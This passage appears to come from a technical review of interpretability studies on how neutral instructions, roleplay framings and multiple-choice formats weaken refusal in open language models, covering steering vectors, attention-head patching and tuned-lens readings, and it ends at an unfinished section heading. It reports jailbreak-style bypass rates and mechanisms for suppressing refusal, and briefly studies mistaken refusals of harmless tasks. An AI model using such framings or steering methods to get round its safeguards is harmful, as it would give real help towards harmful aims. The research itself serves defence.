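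This partial separation is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that their 11 refusal directions raised warranted and unwarranted refusals together. What triggers a refusal may depend on the task even if the model uses much the same mechanism to produce one.

Maskey and colleagues also looked for attention heads responsible for the refusals. In pairs of prompts, one refused and one answered, they copied one head's output at the final token from the answered prompt into the refused one. The most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30 of 32, each turned only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into answers. None of the 15 heads they tried changed any of 10 correct refusals.

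The researchers take this as a sign that many components produce the refusal together. That is plausible, but backup heads could also have hidden the effect of a single change. The results do not show that correct refusals are more robust than mistaken ones. The best heads reversed 6% of mistaken refusals. If a head reversed correct refusals at the same rate, a sample of 10 would still contain no reversals about half the time.

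A model might also refuse mistakenly because it misunderstands the task. Hwang, Kim and colleagues found in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* that models can confuse the text they are supposed to process with an instruction to follow. If a model made this error when asked to translate a dangerous-sounding question, it would respond as though the user had asked the question directly. Its refusal would not be evidence of how translation affects refusal, because the model would not have been translating.

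On that account, mistaken refusals should have activations like those of direct requests. Maskey and colleagues instead found the activations of mistaken refusals inside the corresponding task clusters. This is some evidence against complete confusion, but the shared instruction could keep the activations together even when the model fails to follow it. Confusion would also have to be much more common in some tasks than others to explain the different refusal rates. A simple way to find out how often the model had lost track of the task would be to check whether each refusal mentions it.

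### Instructions unrelated to the harm

In these experiments, the task determines what the model does with the harmful text, so a change in refusal may be entirely appropriate. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by keeping the harmful goal and adding neutral instructions. Refusal fell in models of several types and sizes. The added instructions give the model no better reason to comply, and the answer can be as harmful as before, so this result is much closer to a bypass than a low refusal rate on a word-shuffling task is. Instructions about the format of an answer may work in a similar way.

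To investigate the mechanism, the researchers computed differences in mean activations related to refusal, harm and instructions in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The resulting subspaces partly overlapped, and the geometry of refusal seemed to shift when the prompt included neutral instructions. A steering vector extracted without those instructions was not enough to restore refusal when they were present.

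If the instructions had only weakened the usual refusal signal, adding that signal back should have restored refusal. The failure could mean that the model was already producing a refusal signal, but something else outweighed it or blocked it in later layers. Or the signal could have moved to a different direction, as the shift in geometry suggests. In that case, a vector extracted with the instructions present should restore refusal where the original vector failed. If both vectors failed at comparable strength, the first explanation would be more likely.

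A shift of this kind would also complicate measurements in other studies. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from bare requests and then measure how far framed prompts extend along it. If a framing rotates the refusal signal, the signal's projection on that direction will shrink even if its strength is unchanged, which would look like weakened transfer. Researchers could guard against this error by recomputing the direction from refused and answered prompts that all contain the framing.

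Steering with vectors related to the instructions, but not to refusal, restored refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. This is the most suggestive result for the bypass hypothesis because it links the representation of instructions to the loss of refusal. If the steering worked by weakening the model's representation of the added instructions, it would amount to removing a task representation and seeing refusal return. Supporting that interpretation would require checking that the model had stopped following the neutral instructions and that the same steering did not make it refuse harmless requests.

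## Roleplay framing: harm still registered, refusal weakened

A roleplay framing surrounds a harmful request with a character, a situation and instructions for the answer, but usually leaves the request itself in plain words. The model can therefore still recognise the harm, and Chua and colleagues' readings for personas in Llama suggest that it does. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the point at which refusal then fails in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

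### Matched requests

The researchers took 920 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Each counterpart keeps the topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested, but drops the harmful aim. They put both versions into four framings that present the request as part of someone's professional or scholarly work. Within a pair, the two framed prompts differ only in the request, so the tone and length of the framing can't explain a difference between their activations.

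The framings removed most refusals. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the bare harmful requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of the framed ones. The researchers took the requests that each model refused when bare and split them into those it stopped refusing inside the framing and those it still refused. The second group was often tiny. In one framing, Llama still refused only 4 of 457 AdvBench requests, and for Qwen3 the group was empty in every framing.

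### Two scores for the harm contrast

At each layer, Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations for the harmful requests and for their harmless counterparts. If r is this contrast for bare requests and δ is the contrast for framed ones, then

score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

The score is 1 when the framed contrast is as strong along r as the bare one, and 0 when the framed contrast has no component along r. "Harmfulness retention" is the score at the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" is the score at the start-of-answer tokens. Each uses its own r. The table gives averages for AdvBench over the last quarter of the layers.

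| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | none kept | 0.07 | none kept |

When refusal was lost, the harm contrast at the request kept at least three-quarters of its bare strength. It was no stronger, on the whole, when refusal survived, so the strength of the harm signal at the request does not explain which refusals survived. The contrast at the start of the answer was weaker when refusal was lost than when it survived. The pattern was the same on HarmBench in the first three models. The contrast at the request was 0.79 to 0.85 when refusal was lost, and the contrast at the start of the answer was 0.17 to 0.25 when refusal was lost and 0.35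 to 0.40 when it survived.

Even when the model still refused, more than half of the contrast was gone. The framing seems to weaken the signal for every request, but some keep enough of it for the model to refuse.

Because some groups were small, the researchers repeated the comparison with a single r for both groups and left out framings with few surviving refusals. The gap at the start of the answer remained in all three models that had both groups. The pattern also appeared in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which resisted better. In the one framing they tried on it, harmful compliance (answers that give real help towards a harmful aim) rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. Qwen3 still gave harmful answers to about nine in ten framed requests when it was allowed to reason first.

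### What the scores leave open

The character and part of the scenario come before the request, so they could have lowered the first score, but the closing instructions come after it and could not have. The high scores are therefore evidence about those earlier parts of the framing.

In three of the four models, the bare and framed prompts also differed in whether they included a system message (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). The bare prompts had a generic one, and the framed prompts had none. Gemma's chat template does not accept system messages, so neither type of prompt had one. Gemma shows the same pattern as the other models, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the result.

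A weak score could also mean that the refusal signal had moved to another direction, which was a possible explanation for the effect of neutral instructions on Qwen3-1.7B. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this by splitting the score into two factors:

score = (‖δ‖ / ‖r‖) × cosine similarity of δ and r

In Llama, the framed contrast was shorter than the bare one at the start of the answer and pointed in a different direction. It was 29% as long, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 99% and 0.81 at the request. The change in length distinguished lost from surviving refusals more consistently than the change in direction. The contrast was relatively shorter for lost refusals in all 20 comparisons, while the cosine was lower in 13. In Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, the contrast kept 38% of its length but had a cosine of only 0.14, so its direction changed more than in Llama.

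Part of the drop also follows almost by definition from the model's compliance. When a model is about to refuse a harmful request and answer its harmless counterpart, its states at the start of the two responses should differ in ways that reflect that choice, and those differences should disappear when it is about to answer both, whatever made it comply. The low score shows where the difference between the two requests has faded, not that this caused the compliance.

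The scores help separate weakened transfer from the other explanations. If competition were the explanation, the contrast at the start of the answer should stay close to its bare level, and it does not. Late blocking is harder to exclude with an average over the last layers, because a signal could form normally in the middle of the network and then fade. However, the researchers also averaged over all layers for Llama 70B and for a set of automatically written roleplay prompts, and those averages were only 0.045 to 0.088 when refusal was lost. A strong contrast in the middle layers would normally have produced a higher average, so in these cases the signal was probably weak throughout.

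### Putting the signal back

To test whether the missing contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what the framing had taken away at the start of the answer, r − δ, and added a multiple of it to the framed harmful prompts:

x ← x + α(r − δ)

They call this a repair. At the best layer and strength for each framing, it made Llama refuse every request that the framing had stopped it from refusing. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings restored 71% to 100% of the refusals. In the opposite test, they reduced or reversed the part of the activation along r in bare harmful prompts, and the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of those prompts.

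The repair worked best fairly early, at layer 10 or 11 of 32 in Llama. If late blocking were the explanation, a signal added that early should have failed. But the best results used 1.5 to 3 times the difference that the framing had made, and a signal that strong could overcome a block, so the result doesn't rule out late blocking. The researchers also built the direction from the same requests they tested it on, searched many layers and strengths, and applied the repair only to harmful prompts. The result shows that the model's state at the start of the answer can control refusal under roleplay, but not that the framing works by changing this state.

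On AdvBench, the repair raised Qwen3's refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points in one framing but by only 0.2 in another. Either the framings affect this model differently, or the search missed the right setting for the second one.

### The parts of the framing

The researchers divided each framing into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and answer format, and ran all eight combinations. They kept the system message the same throughout this experiment.

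In Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the average rate of harmful compliance was 13.9% for bare requests. Adding only the persona, the scenario or the closing instructions raised it by 3.7 to 12.5 points, but adding all three raised it to 80.2%. Across all four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate by 38.4 points, and then adding the persona raised it by another 12.4. How the model is told to handle the request therefore seems to matter at least as much as the character it is told to play. This gives some support to a task-based explanation, though each part of the prompt does several things at once.

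The model that judged the answers marked 16% of them as uncertain. If all of these judgements had gone the other way, the scenario would still have increased harmful compliance, but the persona could have had no effect or reduced it.

Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to remove the internal effect of a part while leaving the prompt alone. They averaged the start-of-answer states for harmful requests with and without the part, and added the difference:

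v = mean state without the part − mean state with the part

This is the study's closest test of whether removing a task representation restores refusal. Without the persona, steering against the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models, and steering against the closing instructions reduced it by 10.9 to 35.0 points.

But the same steering made models refuse harmless requests. For the scenario, these refusals rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The researchers built the vector only from harmful requests, which the models refused more often without the scenario. The vector therefore contains the difference between refusing and complying as well as the difference the scenario makes, so adding it may simply add refusal. A vector built from the harmless counterparts would contain the scenario with much less of the refusal.

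Some of Gemma's new refusals replaced answers that were already useless. In one framing, the judge classed 81.8% of its answers to harmless requests as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before steering. After steering, the share of useful answers rose from 9.3% to over 40%, because many of the refusals included sensible advice.

### Swapping the outputs of three attention heads

A more precise experiment used only Llama 3.1 8B and one of the four framings, without its persona. The researchers ran each harmful request twice, with and without the scenario, and kept the closing instructions in both runs. In the run with the scenario, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from the run without it. They did this only at the start-of-answer tokens.

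Replacing the outputs of the three selected heads reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. Replacing the outputs of two random groups of three heads in the same layer did not reduce harmful compliance. Replacing those of a third random group reduced it by 37.2 points, but that group contained one of the three selected heads. Replacing the outputs of all the heads in the layer also reduced it by 37.2 points. This is a smaller reduction than from replacing the three selected heads alone, so other heads in the layer must partly counteract them.

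Errors in judging the answers are unlikely to explain an effect this large, since at least 145 of the 516 judgements would have to change to erase it. However, 230 of the 258 test requests had already appeared in earlier stages of the project.

Unlike the steering, the swap hardly changed how often Llama refused harmless requests. In that test, the replacement outputs came from the same harmless request without the scenario, so they probably contributed little to refusal. Because only 14.3% of Llama's answers to these framed harmless requests were useful before the swap, the test could miss considerable damage to Llama's ability to help.

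Two accounts of the three heads fit these results. The heads may carry a representation of the scenario that suppresses refusal, as the bypass hypothesis requires. Or they may normally carry the harm signal from the request to the start of the answer, and the scenario may draw their attention elsewhere. In the second case, the swap restores the missing harm signal, and the heads need not represent a task. The researchers did not test whether the swap raises their score for refusal transfer, so it remains unclear whether the heads are involved in the weakened contrast.

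The reverse swap, which put the heads' outputs from the scenario run into the run without a scenario, had a smaller effect, raising harmful compliance by 20.5 points. The heads' outputs therefore account for much of the lost refusal when the whole scenario is present, but on their own they fall far short of reproducing the scenario's effect. Other components may produce the rest of the effect, or may sustain refusal when these heads do not support it.

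The closing instructions work through different parts of the model. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5. The MLP's effect did not shrink when the researchers held those heads at their original values, so they found no sign that it acts through them. Holding a later MLP fixed did weaken the scenario heads' effect, but holding a neighbouring MLP fixed weakened it just as much. The researchers therefore identified influential components in Llama, but no pathway between them.

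Chowdhury and colleagues had even less success with the persona. Across the eight layers they screened, replacing the attention or MLP output with the output recorded without the persona changed harmful compliance by at most 4.7 points. Playing a character may depend on many components at once, as Brumley and colleagues' results on tone suggest, or its influence may lie outside those layers.

### Carrying out an activity and analysing it

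Chowdhury and colleagues also suspected that the three scenario heads help to distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. They tested this with three versions of each kind of instruction, keeping the harmful request and the rest of the prompt the same. On a sample of 32 requests, Llama refused every prompt with an instruction to carry out the activity, but gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of the prompts with an instruction to analyse it.

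They then copied the heads' outputs from the "carry out" prompts into the "analyse" prompts. Harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points, while the same swap with random heads changed it by no more than about 3 points. This is the closest of the roleplay experiments to the hypothesis, because the request stays the same while the prompt assigns a different operation, and an internal state that depends on the operation changes whether the model refuses.

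The heads' outputs depend partly on the exact wording of the instruction. Swapping them between two wordings of the "analyse" instruction would have had no effect if they represented only the operation, but one such swap lowered harmful compliance by 12.5 points and another raised it by 25.0. Changing the operation had larger effects, so the operation may well account for some of the result, but the researchers did not isolate a clean representation of either task.

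Another difficulty is that Llama refused all the "carry out" prompts, so the outputs copied from those runs may have carried refusal with them. The experiment would show the same drop in harmful compliance if the heads carried refusal and did not represent the difference between doing and analysing. Copying the outputs from a harmless request with a "carry out" instruction would help to separate these explanations, because such a run contains the operation but little or no refusal.

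The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of a fictional framing, because the closing instructions still referred to a simulation in every version. The "carry out" and "analyse" prompts were therefore both requests for a kind of roleplay.

### A persona vector that acts late

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue for late blocking. They computed a "compliant persona" vector and added it to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 20, rather than putting a persona in the prompt with the harmful request. They tested the models on 313 harmful prompts, first with the vector alone and then with a second intervention meant to restore refusal.

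| Intervention | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, with its direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, with its direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, with its direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, with its direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
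| Persona vector, with the refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona vector, with the refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a refusal, but that the persona stops them from expressing it in the late layers. They give most weight to the recovery at layer 20. That result is uninformative because they also added the vector at layer 20, so removing its direction there just cancels the intervention. The failure at layer 18 is also uninformative, because the vector has not yet been added at that layer.

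The added vector stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. When the researchers removed it at layer 22, Llama recovered most of its refusals, so the vector's effect on earlier layers had done little to weaken refusal permanently. When they removed it at layer 24, Llama refused only about half of the prompts. Much of the vector's lasting effect on refusal therefore develops over a few late layers. Qwen shows a similar drop in refusals between the same two layers.

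This is good evidence that a block on refusal can operate late in the network, but not that roleplay prompts create such a block. The layers before 20 processed each request without any persona, so they could compute a refusal as usual. But a persona in the prompt can affect the computation from the first layers, and Chowdhury and colleagues' averages over all layers suggest that the refusal signal under roleplay is often weak from early on.

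In Zhong and Li's experiment, adding the early refusal signal at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but the signal may have broken the text, in which case this result is little evidence for late blocking. In Llama, 95.8% of the outputs in that condition counted as successful bypasses because Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier, flagged nearly all of them as unsafe. Yet a judge that rated harmful detail from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), which also used Llama Guard as the main judge, reports a similar result. When Llama 3.1 8B was pushed along a refusal direction from the residual stream by 15% of the activation's length, none of its answers were coherent, yet the measured attack success rate was 100%.

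### Whether the vector cancels refusal directly

Zhong and Li reject the explanation that their persona vector simply subtracts from the refusal signal, because the vector is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But cosine similarity ignores the vector's length. At a cosine of −0.18, adding the vector subtracts 18% of its length from the refusal signal, which could be a large reduction if the vector is long. Cosines with random directions were below 0.05 in size, so the overlap is small but real. Removing the persona vector at layer 22 also removes this overlap, so the recovery there fits direct subtraction as well as it fits a block. Removing the refusal component from the persona vector before adding it could have distinguished the two, but Zhong and Li did not test this.

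Work on other steering vectors suggests that the overlap matters. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studies six models and reports that vectors for traits unrelated to safety also weaken refusal, and that the size of this effect correlates with their overlap with the refusal direction. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the rate of successful attacks from 4% to 42%. Self-awareness is not a persona built for compliance, so a loss of refusal after steering need not be specific to personas.

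Zhong and Li's vector may not represent a persona either. They computed it from the difference between instructions to answer fully and instructions to be evasive, and some of the evasive instructions explicitly told the model to refuse. The vector could therefore represent permission to answer, or the absence of an order to refuse.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a comparable vector for compliance, learned from harmless data. It reduced refusal in every model tested and moved the activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. This would fit a loss of the harm signal better than a later block on refusal. A vector that made the models produce JSON, a structured data format, also reduced refusal, but by less.

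When the persona vector was added, most of Llama's lost refusals did not become harmful help. Only 42.2% of its outputs were successful bypasses, while 56.2% were degenerate, meaning that the model neither refused nor gave an answer the judges considered harmful, and typically wrote something incoherent or off-topic. The degenerate category is broad, since it included 25.9% of Qwen's outputs without any steering, and Llama stayed coherent on 50 harmless prompts with the vector added. Zhong and Li removed a random direction as a control but never added a random vector of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the disruption would have come from adding any vector that large at layer 20.

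### Returning the model to its usual role

A persona direction built from actual roleplay leads to a different result. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three larger models play 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and prophets, and recorded their activations as they answered ordinary questions. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's default behaviour:

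Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation in character

The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual role as an assistant. Zhong and Li measured it in their own two models and found it nearly perpendicular to both their compliance vector and the refusal direction, so the compliance vector does not mainly move the model out of that role.

Lu and colleagues then gave the models harmful questions along with personas likely to answer them. The models responded harmfully in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the activations back towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful responses significantly. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a steered model asked in character about disrupting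 a business suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

They also tried a gentler intervention that changes an activation only when it has drifted too far:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is a threshold taken from the models' typical activations. The formula raises the projection of h on the axis to τ if it is lower, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Applying it over a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

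These experiments change the representation of the role and leave the refusal direction alone, so they are better evidence than most that a role representation helps to cause harmful answers. In Qwen3 32B, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant role, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This does not support the idea that leaving the assistant role simply switches refusal off. The character's own values evidently matter, and taking on a role may change what the model treats as a good answer. If so, restoring the usual role can make the answer safe without producing a refusal, and an experiment that counts only refusals would miss much of the effect.

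## Multiple-choice formats: choosing an answer against refusing

A multiple-choice question can be answered with a single letter, so it requires far less writing than a roleplay. This makes it easier to compare choosing an answer with refusing, because both show up in the first token the model writes. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two models the same questions in two forms, one to be answered with a letter and the other in the model's own words.

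The questions come from WMDP, a public benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make open-ended versions, the researchers removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. They ran each open question ten times on Llama 3.1 8B and eight times on Qwen3 8B. Llama refused in about 10% of runs and Qwen in about 1%. In multiple-choice form, the most likely first token was almost always a letter, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its open runs. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused.

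Answering with a letter reveals less than an open answer, because it only picks out one of four options the user already has, so it is at most a mild bypass. Even when harm is not at issue, the format seems to discourage models from abstaining. Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models picked an option when every option was wrong, although they could have declined to choose.

### Reading predictions from the middle layers

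To see when each model settles on its first token, the researchers used a method called the tuned lens. It builds on a simpler method, the logit lens. The logit lens computes the model's token scores, or logits, from the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h(ℓ))

Here W contains the output vectors of all tokens, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it scores the tokens. The results are often hard to interpret because earlier layers may represent information in a form that W does not fit. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction for each layer:

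tuned lens scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the constant vector b to bring the lens's probabilities q as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p. It does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all tokens y

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

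In the multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model tended to refuse the open version. The researchers tracked refusal through the token "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers. In the open prompts, this token's probability rose gradually from around layer 11 in Llama, and rose further for questions that Llama often refused. In the multiple-choice prompts, it stayed near zero in every layer.

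That flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each format. On multiple-choice prompts, the model's final output is nearly always a letter, so training pushes the lens to give the refusal token almost no probability at any layer. The constant b can do much of this whatever the prompt contains. The rise of the correct letter is more informative, since b is the same for every prompt and so cannot pick out the right letter from the four.

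A lens can also miss information that the model uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model towards a task even when neither kind of lens can decode the answer from them. The multiple-choice runs could similarly contain a refusal signal that the lenses can't decode.

The layer numbers are approximate too. In an example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the same computation became visible about six layers earlier through a tuned lens than through a logit lens. Refusal appeared at layer 11 and the answer letter at layer 15, but these were measured with different lenses, so the gap does not firmly establish which process starts first.

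### How a model picks a letter

Experiments on harmless questions support the finding that models choose the letter in the middle layers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used questions as simple as what colour corn is, with the options in different orders. The experiments copied the state at the last token from a run where the right answer was, for example, B into one where it was A. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model, copying the state after layer 24 switched the answer, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for most of the effect. Later layers then raised the chosen letter's score, so the model first chooses a letter and then amplifies it, mostly using different components for each step.

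Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models factual questions along with passages arguing for a wrong option, and kept cases where the passage changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, one attention head in layer 17 had by far the largest influence on the model's choice. Replacing its output with its output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points. Replacing only its attention pattern raised it by 42 points, so the head mostly copies whichever option it attends to. In Qwen3 4B, the two most influential heads were in layer 24.

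These layers match those where Epifantsev and colleagues saw the answer letter emerge in closely related models. A refusal signal might interfere with the choice at these layers, since anything that redirects these heads' attention can change the answer.

### A threefold fall in cosine similarity

Epifantsev and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts, then measured its cosine similarity with the activations for the WMDP questions. At layer 11 of Llama, the questions the model usually refused in open form had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a cosine similarity of about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts.

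The researchers call this a suppression of the refusal signal, but a fall in cosine does not by itself show that the signal became weaker. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and extends 11 units along the refusal direction. Its cosine is 11/100, or 0.11. The rest of the activation, perpendicular to that direction, has a length of

√(100² − 11²) = 99.4

Now suppose that the multiple-choice format adds information about options and letters, which triples the perpendicular part to 298.2 and leaves the refusal part at 11. The new length is

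√(298.2² + 11²) = 298.4

and the cosine is 11/298.4, or 0.037. This is about what the researchers measured, although the projection on the refusal direction has not changed at all. If the length had stayed at 100, the same cosine would mean that the projection had fallen from 11 to 3.7.

A threefold difference in length at the same layer and the same kind of token would be surprising, so the projection probably did fall. But a smaller increase in length could account for part of the change, and the study reports neither projections nor lengths. *COSMIC* (2025) defends cosine similarity for work on refusal because the measure captures changes in direction rather than magnitude, but for the same reason cosine similarity can't settle this question. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports more by comparing refusals with control prompts that have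 the same structure and giving the size of each refusal shift both along a shared direction and perpendicular to it.

Dilution alone could affect whether the model refuses. A multiple-choice format could leave the refusal signal intact but add its own content to the residual stream. Transformer layers rescale the stream before reading it, so the refusal signal would make up a smaller share of what the next layer receives. This would be a form of competition between the format's content and the refusal signal.

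Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that the zero vector does not represent an absence of refusal, because typical activations lie far from it. A cosine of 0.035 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the cosine for suitable harmless prompts. The benign prompts are one such comparison, but harmless multiple-choice questions would be a better one, because the format itself could shift every activation along the refusal direction, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

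A comparison within each format avoids much of this difficulty. In open form, questions that Llama refused more often had higher cosines, but in multiple-choice form, the cosines hardly differed between these groups of questions. A shift common to all multiple-choice prompts could not remove the differences between groups, and tripling the vectors' length would only shrink them to about a third. The near-absence of differences is therefore better evidence for a weaker refusal signal than the threefold fall in the cosines. In Qwen, the cosines were near zero in both formats and only 67 questions had drawn a refusal, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as suggestive.

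The choice of a letter also cannot explain the lower cosine, which was measured at an earlier layer and an earlier token. In Llama, the researchers measured the cosine at the fifth-last token of the prompt, the marker that closes the user's turn. The lens tracked the letter at the last token, where it emerged in layers 15 to 18. Something in the prompt must have weakened the signal before the model settled on a letter.

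### The instruction to give only a letter

To find out what in the prompt was responsible, Epifantsev and colleagues kept the question and the four options the same and varied the instructions. One part said the question was multiple-choice, and the other, the format instruction, told the model to reply with only a letter. They tested three wordings of each part, in either the system message or the user's turn.

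For 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt had the options but no instructions. Telling Llama that the question was multiple-choice left this probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the format instruction reduced it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The wording and position of the instruction made little difference. Qwen also chose a letter only when the prompt included the format instruction.

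The options alone therefore leave much of the refusal in place. By definition, Llama had refused these questions in at least six of ten open runs, so a refusal probability of about 0.5 is not far below the rate expected without options. As with the loss of refusal after neutral instructions in Qwen3-1.7B, an instruction about the form of the answer changed how the model responded to the same content.

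The instruction may create a task representation that keeps the refusal signal from forming, as the bypass hypothesis requires, or it may simply forbid the usual opening of a refusal. A model that follows instructions closely will give "I" a low probability when told to write only a letter, even if it would otherwise have refused. The low cosine at layer 11 favours the first explanation, because it shows a change well before the model produces a token. But if the refusal direction mainly represents the words of a refusal, as Zhao and colleagues thought possible, forbidding those words could lower the cosine too.

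The experiment cannot show whether the instruction affected how Llama recognised harm. The instruction came before the question in both positions, so it could have changed how the model processed the question. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a harmfulness direction at the question, so the model may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm but transferred that information less strongly.

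### Removing the heads that favour letters

The study's main causal test removed attention heads. The researchers scored each head by how much its output directly raised the logits of the four letters:

score = average over questions of Σ u(y) · norm(o), summed over y = A, B, C, D

where o is the head's output and u(y) is the output vector for letter y. They then replaced the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama with zeros or with average outputs from open questions it never refused. On multiple-choice versions of questions that Llama usually refused in open form, this had the following effect.

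| | Correct letter | Refusal token | Difference between their logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads in place | 0.77 | 0.0075 | 4.6 |
| Ten heads removed | 0.645 | 0.05 | 2.6 |

The first two columns use the midpoints of narrow reported ranges. The last column is calculated from them, since the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little.

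Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing an answer competes with refusal. The refusal token became more than six times as likely, but some increase was inevitable. The model converts logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z), summed over all tokens

The probabilities must add up to 1, so if one token loses probability, the others gain it. If only the correct letter's logit had fallen, every other token would have gained by the same factor:

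(1 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.77) = 1.54

This would have raised the refusal token's probability from 0.0075 to about 0.012, so redistribution from the correct letter explains only about a tenth of the increase.

But the researchers had selected heads that raise all four letters' logits. Removing these heads should lower all four, which leaves much more probability for other tokens. In the table, the difference between the correct letter's logit and the refusal token's logit shrank by about 2.1. The letter's logit could have fallen, the refusal token's could have risen, or both could have changed. If the letters initially held nearly all the probability, a fall of 2.1 for the correct letter and a somewhat smaller fall for the others would explain the whole increase in refusal, with no change in the refusal token's logit.

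Removing random heads does not rule this out, because it did not make the answer letters less likely. Reporting logits as well as probabilities would help, because probabilities alone don't show whether a token's own logit changed or those of competing tokens did. Wiegreffe and colleagues use both measures for this reason.

If redistribution explains the increase, the result still fits a weak form of competition, in which the letters score higher than the refusal token. It would not support the larger claim that choosing a letter prevents a refusal signal from forming. The removed heads are in layers 24 to 31, long after the letter emerges, so they probably amplify a choice the model has already made. A test of the larger claim would have to target the middle-layer heads that make the choice, such as the one Sun and colleagues found in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B.

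The effect is also small. With ten heads removed, the correct letter was still about 13 times as likely as the refusal token. The refusal token's probability had reached about 0.5 without the format instruction, so removing the heads restored less than a tenth of the probability that the instruction seems to take away. In the instruction experiment, the refusal token already had a probability of about 0.05 with the format instruction in place and every head intact, so differences in the prompts or questions can evidently change that probability as much as removing the heads did.

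Removing the heads did not always bring the refusal token back. It failed in Llama when a system message forced the model to answer with a letter, and it failed in Qwen, where the letter was also harder to suppress. Qwen rarely refused the open questions, so there may have been little refusal to recover. Epifantsev and colleagues limit their causal claim to Llama for these reasons.

### When refusal disturbs the choice

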